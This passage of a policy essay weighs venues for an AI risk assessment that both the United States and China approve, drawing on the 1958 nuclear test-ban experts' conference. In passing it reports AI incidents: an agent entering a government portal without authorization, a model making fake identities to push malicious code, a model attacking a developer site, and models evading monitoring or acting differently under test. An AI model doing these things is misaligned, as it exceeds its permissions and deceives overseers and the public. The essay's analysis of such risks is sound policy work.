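# Venues for an AI risk assessment approved by the United States and China

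## What a jointly approved assessment is, and where US–China talks stand

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge what existing evidence shows, without doing new research or prescribing policy. The best-known ones come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that has summarized climate science for governments since 1990. A jointly approved assessment of AI risk would be a report like this on the dangers of advanced AI that the United States and China had both formally approved. As of 5 December 2026, neither government had announced one.

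Most developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are based in the United States and China. The two countries' presidents met three times between May and November 2026, and in September their governments agreed on a standing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The officials in the dialogue have no shared account of the evidence to work from.

### How an assessment differs from a treaty, a statement and a test

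Unlike a treaty, an assessment creates no legal obligations for the governments that approve it. The IPCC's climate assessments, for example, describe how temperatures respond to emissions, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty that commits its members to submit plans for cutting emissions.

A joint political statement records a position that leaders have taken, and they need not give evidence for it. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment about conduct does not address how reliable AI is when it helps interpret radar data or how readily officers defer to a machine's advice, both of which an assessment would have to cover.

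A model test, by contrast, produces new evidence, usually about a single system. Testers give the model a set of tasks and record what it does. The people who write an assessment collect many such tests, check whether the methods were sound and the results agree, and state how confident they are in the findings that hold up. To use an invented example, an assessment might say that "several frontier models have evaded monitoring in controlled tests; evidence that they would do so in ordinary use is limited." A handful of tests could support the first half of that finding, but supporting the second half would require comparing many tests with records from actual use and judging how far the test results apply there.

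### Writing, approving and acting

Experts write a joint assessment, governments approve it, and governments may then act on it. Much confusion about joint assessments comes from treating these three steps as one.

Approval is the formal act by which a government agrees to the text of an assessment or its summary. It can take stronger or weaker forms. Under line-by-line approval, governments must agree to each sentence of a summary before publication. The IPCC uses this procedure for its summaries for policymakers, the short digests at the front of its reports. Under whole-text approval, governments accept or reject a text but cannot edit it. Line-by-line approval lets officials help shape the wording, which gives them more reason to stand by it. It can also lead to dilution, in which a finding loses strength, precision or content because a government had to agree to it.

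Agreement between experts cannot replace either procedure. When an American and a Chinese scientist sign the same text, their signatures do not count as approval by either government, even if both governments privately welcome it.

Approval also does not guarantee action. The United States joined in approving IPCC summaries for decades, yet it has twice withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. Governments can also act before they approve an assessment. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, although they had no approved account of which incidents would be dangerous. An assessment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, and the case for one must rest on what it would add.

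### Why two rivals might want a shared finding on loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes two incidents that raised concern before the September summit. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Both systems acted without human oversight, but nothing in the article suggests that people struggled to stop them, so neither incident fully meets the definition. Experts would need to judge whether such behavior is an early sign of loss of control, and the two governments currently have no shared answer.

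As competitors in AI, the United States and China have an obvious reason to distrust warnings about it, and in the autumn of 2026 both governments did. AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, had called for tighter regulation of frontier development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings a "fearmongering" tactic to give the United States one. It is hard to see how both charges could be right. A finding approved by both governments would at least be harder for either to dismiss as the other's ploy.

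The two countries' interests also diverge less than usual on loss of control. Unlike a new cyberweapon, which helps its owner against a rival, an AI system that nobody controls would help neither country and could do damage across borders whichever one built it. Each government therefore has some stake in how carefully the other country's developers work. The size of that stake depends on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree widely about that. An assessment would be useful even if it concluded that the danger is remote.

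Another argument for joint approval is that it could help each government learn what the other thinks about the risks. Suppose officials in both capitals privately think that hasty development is dangerous, but neither side knows that the other agrees. Each then expects the other to press ahead, which gives it a reason to do the same. If both publicly approve the same finding that haste is dangerous, each can see that the other has accepted it. The signal is imperfect, since a government can approve a sentence it does not believe. But a published approval is harder to retract than a private remark at a summit, which a government can take back with almost no consequences.

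The most practical use of a jointly approved assessment may be to support the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If experts agreed on which behaviors point towards loss of control, officials could use that agreement as a basis for setting a threshold themselves.

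A shared finding might not slow either country down, because two governments can agree that haste is dangerous and each still prefer that the other slow down first. In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant in the same meeting to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A shared finding also would not let either side inspect the other's laboratories or check that the other was keeping a promise. It could not settle how much risk is worth running for how much benefit, either, because no body of evidence settles that.

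### Four venues and four tests

A jointly approved assessment could come from a bilateral expert group, made up of scientists whom the two governments name for the purpose and reporting to the new dialogue. It could also come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a third candidate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the series, which began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments nominate advisers to it but do not approve its text, so it would need to add an approval step. Finally, the two countries' national academies could run parallel studies on the same questions and compare the results. The American academies already have a suitable format, the consensus study, in which a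 balanced committee of experts writes a report and outside reviewers examine it before release.

Four criteria help in choosing among the venues. Legitimacy is about who would accept the result, including the two governments, other countries, scientists and AI companies. Speed is the time from the evidence cut-off, after which an assessment takes in no new evidence, to publication. Willingness to join is whether Washington and Beijing would both take part. Resistance to dilution is how well a venue can keep a finding from being weakened while governments agree on it.

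The tests can conflict. Including more governments can widen acceptance, but it adds rounds of comment and lets more parties weaken the wording. A government may join more readily if it can veto the wording, but that veto is also the main way the text gets diluted. The speed test is unusually hard to meet here because the diplomacy moves fast. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again in December, so a year-long assessment begun at the May summit would still be unfinished after all four meetings.

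The difficulty with a quick assessment is getting access to the most recent evidence about frontier models, which is held inside companies and, in some cases, governments. A venue that relies on published papers can work in the open but will get that evidence late or never. A venue with confidential access will find it harder to show outsiders why they should believe its conclusions.

### The official record from Geneva to Washington

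The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the Foreign Ministry. The US side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector. They issued separate accounts of the meeting and no joint statement. They did not hold a second round before the Biden administration left office.

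Biden and Xi did later agree on the sentence about nuclear weapons, in Lima on 16 November 2024. This showed that the two governments could agree on a substantive statement about AI, though it was about the easiest one available, since neither wanted to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike.

Talks resumed under Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of discussions on AI safety. Former American officials defended the plan, arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably sees the same opportunity to learn about the United States. That motive could bring both governments into the talks, but it could also make each of them careful about what it discloses.

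The new talks began as part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held shortly before in the United States. The ministry's spokesperson gave AI one sentence, after a list of tariff and investment matters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue was the first under the trade mechanism, but the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier. Berkowitz reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent the weekend before the summit working on the incident channel with Chinese officials, so on the American side the official who handles tariffs now handles AI risk too.

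Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, and China's State Council published its own text on Saturday. Both texts announced a dialogue and an incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

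### One dialogue with two names

ChinaTechNews.com quotes the AI passages of both official texts. They run parallel almost clause for clause, which makes the differences easy to pick out.

| Point | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
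| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general. Berkowitz reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. The State Council's text does not support that claim, and neither does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua that uses "AI" throughout. When Xinhua later summarized the leaders' remarks in Shenzhen, it used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's and "super intelligence" for Trump's in the same article. Each government apparently uses its own term and does not object to the other's.

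That arrangement works well enough for a dialogue, but it would cause more difficulty in an assessment. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" more narrowly than "AI", to mean systems that far exceed human ability in nearly every field. A mandate to study the risks of "SI" could therefore be read to cover every chatbot now in use or only machines that may not exist yet, and a government that disliked a finding about present-day models could argue that it fell outside the scope. If governments had to approve the text line by line, they might disagree even about the title. The experts could get around this by defining the scope in terms of what systems can do and letting each government choose the term for its own version.

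Both texts provide for an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, but neither assigns anyone to write down what the evidence shows.

### The November exchange, Shenzhen and Miami

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* Her reply, like the Commerce Ministry's September announcement, suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which led for China in Geneva, may not be running this dialogue.

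The fullest official description of its purpose comes from Bessent. In a speech for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which the Treasury released on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists what he expected from it:

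- an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release;
- an exchange on keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
- a direct channel through which either country can promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models.

The exchange on testing comes closest to a jointly approved assessment but still falls well short of one. By comparing methods, each side learns how the other looks for danger, but neither has to share its results or agree on what they mean. The exchange could still make a jointly approved assessment easier to reach, because two governments that test models in similar ways would find it easier to accept a shared interpretation of the results.

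It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November it had not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers the leaders' remarks on AI but mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Bessent had said that he would attend the Shenzhen meeting and that it would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation, or talks around it, as the exchange. They may also have met without publicity or postponed the exchange. No list of attendees has been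 found. The September session within the trade consultations is therefore the only meeting of the new talks that officials have clearly confirmed.

In Shenzhen, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". Two months earlier in Washington, he had spoken of guarding together against "misuse or malicious use", a different concern about people doing harm with AI that works as they intend. Two sentences from summit readouts are weak evidence of a change in policy, but they do show that China's president has now raised the subject of loss of control with his American counterpart, though without using the term.

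Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. He then told NBC that the two leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the same day, he spoke against global rules that could constrain the technology. An assessment that prescribes no policy is not a global rule, but an administration wary of such rules might see the assessment as the first step towards them.

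The remarks were friendly, but on 16 November the United States had announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that agricultural trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy.

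Trump and Xi's next opportunity to meet is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent said it would be their fourth meeting of the year, and RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump said Xi would attend. There is no known plan for an AI session there or for an announcement about the dialogue.

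## The case for a bilateral expert group

Under this option, Washington and Beijing would each name scientists to a single group, which would write a text for both governments to approve. Its main attraction is that no other government has to approve the text, even if other countries resent the arrangement. Before the September summit, Bessent asked for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Those two governments have the most influence over the companies that build frontier models, so a finding they both accept could have more effect than one accepted by a hundred other governments but not by these two.

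A bilateral group would also bring fewer agendas than a larger one. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh made this argument for keeping an incident channel bilateral. The argument is stronger for a risk assessment, because every participant must approve the text.

China now has its own evidence to bring to an expert group. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in early October, compared with about 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmarks are a rough guide, but a gap that small suggests Chinese laboratories can observe many of the same dangerous behaviors in their own systems.

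The group could report to the SI Dialogue, the governmental talks agreed in September, so it would not require a new institution. This would also give it official standing, which matters a good deal in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said at an October event that people on the Chinese side take a "green light from the top" as permission to engage.

A closed group could also discuss evidence that neither government would publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, is the main American tester of frontier models. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret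 setting since April 2024.

No American official will share those nuclear results with a Chinese delegation, but the United States could share other information without publishing it. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggested that the United States brief Chinese officials on how an internal OpenAI model came to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and then take their questions. A scientist can learn a lot from an hour-long briefing of this kind, including details that a company's lawyers would remove from a public report.

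### Four plans for the dialogue

In 2026, American think tanks published at least four plans for how the two governments should use their talks. None includes a joint written assessment.

The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", which means moderating the speed of AI development. It proposes a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and nongovernmental safety groups to explore a Chinese suggestion of joint testing for capabilities that could cause serious harm. The plan also calls for a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require both sides to slow down, and a statement by the two presidents on loss of control of AI. Neither text would include an assessment of evidence, so the definition would not establish how close today's models are to posing such a threat.

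In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose something much more modest. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander rule out a treaty and even shared norms as goals, and they would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The risks they list are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and reliability failures that damage critical infrastructure. They do not list loss of control by name, although the talks would cover techniques for keeping models contained.

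Their stated aim is a "common understanding" of those risks, which is close to the purpose of an assessment, but they do not ask anyone to write it down. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. By their account, each government already held that policy for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes a dialogue modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren concluded that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Their dialogue would have a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. It would develop shared definitions and taxonomies,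 exchange information routinely, set procedures for incident alerts and review incidents afterwards. Both sides would have to agree on the text of a shared taxonomy, so this plan involves more joint writing than the Brookings one. However, the taxonomy would only sort risks into types and would not cover how likely or serious each one is.

The Asia Society's roadmap is as much a forecast as a proposal. It forecasts that one to two years of work will produce a layered arrangement, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight above them and a few narrow confidence-building measures. The agenda would start with cybersecurity and biosecurity, and would include loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario.

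MacCarthy and Schonander want to prevent bargaining, which is a sensible reason to avoid a joint text, because officials start to bargain once they have a draft. But an exchange that leaves no agreed record depends on the people who took part. The Geneva talks of 2024 lapsed with the administration that held them, and a successor had no shared findings to build on.

### The Conference of Experts, 1958

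The United States and the Soviet Union once gave scientists nearly the same job, asking them whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. The United States had long refused any arms agreement without a way to monitor it, while the Soviet Union wanted a test ban first and monitoring later. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out a monitoring system before the diplomats negotiated. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic, but he accepted a month later. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, traces what followed.

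The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 and held 30 sessions. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada sat as one team, opposite separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. Scoville's account for the CIA, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, called the meeting in effect a conference of two sides, because the other Eastern delegates only presented papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared. Washington deliberately picked scientists with different views on a test ban. The physicist Ernest Lawrence opposed one, Robert Bacher moderately favored one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he foresaw no need to give the team political guidance.

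Politics took up the first two days anyway. The Soviets wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, and they dropped the demand only after asking for a day's delay, evidently to consult Moscow. After that, the talks were mostly technical. The Soviets tended to make detection look easy, while the Western side stressed the difficulties.

Data could still change the experts' minds. The Soviets used theory to propose long ranges for detecting explosions by sound. Three Western scientists then worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were far shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

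Underground explosions were the hardest problem, because their seismic waves look much like those of earthquakes. The West calculated that identifying one-kiloton underground blasts anywhere in the world would take about 650 stations. The Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested raising the threshold to five kilotons, which brought the Western estimate to 160–170 and the Soviet one to 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure, along with about ten ships, just before the conference ended.

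That meant 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, each with a staff of 30 or more. The Soviets also agreed to sampling flights with foreign observers aboard and to inspections of suspicious sites. Scoville, who plainly sympathizes with the Western side, described all three as political concessions. If he is right, the agreed number of stations reflected both the physics and Moscow's wish for a deal.

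Every delegation accepted the final report, which found it "technically feasible" to build a "workable and effective control system". The system would identify at least 90 percent of five-kiloton seismic events and leave perhaps 20 to 100 a year for inspectors to check. The work took less than eight weeks, and diplomats began negotiating a test ban on 31 October.

### The new data and the split of 1959

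The report's weakness was that its seismic estimates relied on a single underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. Knowledge of underground tests was still "sketchy" (The Harvard Crimson, 1959). In October 1958 the United States completed Hardtack II, a series that included seven underground explosions, five of which produced significant seismic waves. American seismologists concluded from the series that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought.

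The conference had dissolved by then, so in early January 1959 American negotiators took the new analysis to the diplomats. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider it, and Soviet seismologists did not join their American and British colleagues in Technical Working Group 2 until November. Fisk was there again, and so was Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who had led the Soviet delegation the year before.

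Fedorov wanted a test ban, and the case for one depended on the 1958 report, so he defended the report as though it were legally binding. His colleagues argued that readings from the American seismographs were irrelevant because the instruments did not match the 1958 specification. Fisk answered that no existing instrument, including the Soviet ones, matched it.

The most consequential dispute was over two short formulas. Each side fitted a line to the explosion data, relating the seismic magnitude M to the yield Y in kilotons:

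- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the Americans predicted a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The two predictions match at about 45 kilotons. Below that, the gap widens as the yield falls, so the two sides disagreed most about the small explosions that a country would choose if it were cheating.

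A difference of half a magnitude matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviets first said 7,400 and then 3,000. If the American figure was right, inspectors would have had to search for a bomb among more than eight times as many earthquakes as the final Soviet figure implied.

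Much of this gap came from choices about which data to use. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from two Californian stations that had recorded low magnitudes, and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion. The Americans kept all of them. The two sides also disagreed about a new American theory that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Hans Bethe, who supported arms control, and Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, both defended the theory. The Soviets suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal.

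Barth found that by the end, an expert's nationality perfectly predicted his position. The delegations could not agree on findings, so each reported its own. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the American account as *Report of the Delegation of the United States* (1960). In 1963 the governments settled for a treaty that did not ban underground testing.

Barth found little sign that the scientists were following political orders. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and Washington had not instructed its team to stress disagreement. The data were uncertain enough that each side could sincerely interpret them in the way that suited its government.

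A few months earlier, in July 1959, another working group, on high-altitude tests, was close to an agreed report, according to *A-Test Ban Talks* (1959), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The 1958 conference had recommended no specific method for detecting those tests, and this group may have done better partly because neither delegation had an agreed figure to defend.

### How far the comparison holds

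Approval made the 1958 findings harder to correct. A seismologist who revised the earthquake count also reopened a bargain over how many foreigners would work on Soviet soil. The same could happen with AI. Suppose both governments approved a finding that current models cannot evade monitoring for long. Whichever government wanted fewer restrictions would have reason to defend it, and a laboratory that got contrary results six months later would be drawn into a diplomatic quarrel.

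The evidence on loss of control is similarly thin. It consists of a handful of incidents and many laboratory tests, and experts dispute how relevant the tests are to ordinary use. As in 1958, much of the important new data would come from the American side, which would give the other side grounds for suspicion.

In some respects AI is the harder case. The Geneva experts had a question with a numerical answer, and they agreed on the basic physics. "Loss of control" has no unit of measurement, and the Center for American Progress cites the researcher Zilan Qian on the many definitions in use in China alone. Earthquakes also don't change from year to year, whereas developers replace frontier models within months, so a finding about AI could be correct when the experts wrote it and out of date by the time their governments approved it. Access to evidence would be harder too. Governments owned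 the nuclear data, but private companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, and neither delegation could promise to share it on their behalf.

Experts should have less reason to slant their findings now than in 1958, though, because less depends on the result. The 1958 report was the foundation for a treaty, while the promises made so far under the SI Dialogue cover only an exchange of views and an alert channel. James Andrew Lewis, a former negotiator with China, said at the October event that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, partly because the necessary data do not exist. The pressure on experts would grow if the governments tied the findings to limits on development, as they might under the Center for American Progress plan.

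### From mandate to draft

A workable group could borrow from the four plans and avoid some of the mistakes of 1959. It would start with a single written mandate from both governments. Technical Working Group 2 spent its opening sessions arguing about what to discuss because each delegation had its own instructions. The mandate should direct the group to assess the evidence on a few named risks and should exclude policy advice. It should also exclude chip export controls, which the American side kept out of the incident-channel proposal in September, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

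Each government would name one co-chair, preferably a working scientist, and the two would be jointly responsible for the whole text. Fisk and Fedorov led opposing teams, so each had a side to defend. Co-chairs would still feel some of that pressure, but sharing responsibility for the report would give them both a reason to want it to succeed.

Perhaps ten members from each country would be enough. They should hold differing views on how dangerous AI is, as the American team of 1958 did on the test ban, because a finding that skeptics have signed is harder to dismiss. Many suitable people already know one another through Track 2 dialogues, in which scholars and former officials talk without speaking for their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI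 Risks a Priority*.

Delegations need to match in expertise as much as in rank. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the poor results of the 2024 Geneva meeting on a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials. The Asia Society, however, describes the Americans as generalists too. On either account, few people in the room could have discussed test results with a counterpart.

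The members would next agree on their questions, before looking at the evidence. They could start from existing common ground. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages and found areas of strong and moderate overlap in how they describe risks and propose to govern them. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) suggested organizing the talks around the Safety Report's categories of misuse by nonstate actors, malfunction and systemic risk.

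Loss of control should be on the list as well. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, raised it with researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April and concluded that there was a basis for structured talks, though they had gone there to make that case. The group's question should be narrow enough to answer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has proposed that the two countries discuss how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognize a test. The group could ask how often systems have done this and how far it undermines existing safety results.

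Setting rules of evidence would be the most delicate part. Chinese researchers have argued that a serious assessment requires access to the models themselves, which Washington tends to interpret as a request for sensitive technology. The group could avoid this problem by agreeing on a set of tasks for each country to run on its own models. Members would then exchange results and methods, but not the models. Chan's idea of "selective sharing" is similar. He would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and expand from there. Neither side could fully check the other's results, so the report would have to label every finding that depended on unpublished tests.

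The members should also decide which data they will accept before they see any. If the seismologists of 1959 had agreed beforehand on how to treat outlying stations, Riznichenko would have had less freedom to exclude readings, and the Americans would have had less reason to suspect him.

Mixed pairs, one author from each country, could then draft each finding in English and Chinese at the same time, which would expose ambiguous terms early. Where the pairs could not agree, they would print both estimates with the reason for the difference. In 1959, such pairs would have given both 3,000 and 25,000 as estimates of the earthquake count and explained that the answer depended largely on which explosions and stations to include. Diplomats could have used such a report, and researchers could have learned from it which measurements to make next.

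### Clearance in two capitals

The draft would then go to the two governments, where nobody has clear authority over it. The Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models have little power, and the powerful agencies cannot test them. From its account of each agency's role, the work of staffing and clearing a text might fall out like this:

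| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support | CAISI; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Security review | National Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
| Regulation and industry | Commerce Department | Cyberspace Administration; industry ministry; state planning commission |
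| Diplomatic wording | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Link to the SI Dialogue | Treasury | Commerce Ministry |
| Final approval | White House | Senior Party leadership |

CAISI would be the natural place for the American staff, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all let it evaluate their models. But those arrangements are voluntary, and CAISI is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the office's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. It would struggle to defend a finding that the president's advisers disliked. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and the Treasury has little background in AI.

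China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes that tests no models itself, although several members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank to direct the security and planning agencies. The Cyberspace Administration has more influence. It regulates generative AI and sits below a Party commission whose members include Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

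Drafters could work from China's public AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025. It covers loss of control and grades risks by severity, and reusing its terms would give Chinese agencies a text in language they already know. Drafters could borrow less from the American executive order of June 2026, because it concentrates on cyber risks and provides for a classified benchmark.

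Because so many agencies are involved, the simplest safeguard is for each government to name one clearing office before drafting begins and give it a deadline. Elmgren and Koh suggested pairing the State Department with CAISI, and China's Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, for the incident channel they proposed. Since then, the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry have taken the lead in the talks, so those two would probably have to share the job. Officials could remove secrets, but they would send any objection to a finding to the co-chairs in writing, with reasons.

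An AI group could send its findings to both capitals for clearance one at a time, without waiting for a complete draft. The 1958 conference similarly kept working while one issue was unresolved. When the Soviet delegation stalled for several weeks over sampling flights, apparently while it waited for instructions, the conference moved on to other subjects until an answer came.

The group could also publish its findings one at a time, each in both languages on the same day. Every finding would carry a cut-off date for its evidence and a date on which it would lapse unless the group renewed it. The group would continue to receive new data, so nobody would have to persuade diplomats to reconvene it, as the Americans had to in 1959. Publishing in parts would also protect the work against a crisis. Elmgren and Koh recall that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United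 States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. If a dispute over Taiwan or chips suspended the group halfway through, the findings both governments had approved would already be public.

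## The case for the UN scientific panel

The UN Panel already has 40 members, rules, a small staff and a published report. The scientists who cleared that report's text included two Americans and two Chinese. To set up a bilateral group, the United States and China would have to agree on co-chairs, a mandate and a first meeting.

The Panel also has a wider political base than the two governments could build by themselves. The UN General Assembly adopted its charter, resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025, so neither the United States nor China objected strongly enough to ask for one. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information center in Washington, and a dispute over Taiwan or chips would not cut them short.

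Rivals may also find the Panel's work easier to accept because it makes no recommendations. Maria Ressa, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, told reporters at the launch that this made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing", according to a machine-generated transcript from UN Transcripts.

### The rules in resolution 79/325

The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government. The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended candidates, whom the General Assembly then appointed. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, mix of disciplines, region and gender. UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose their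 financial, professional and personal interests, and members must continue to do so during their terms.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China are both at that limit:

- The American members are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist at the University of Colorado.
- The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs the ZJ Lab, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Their posts appear in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

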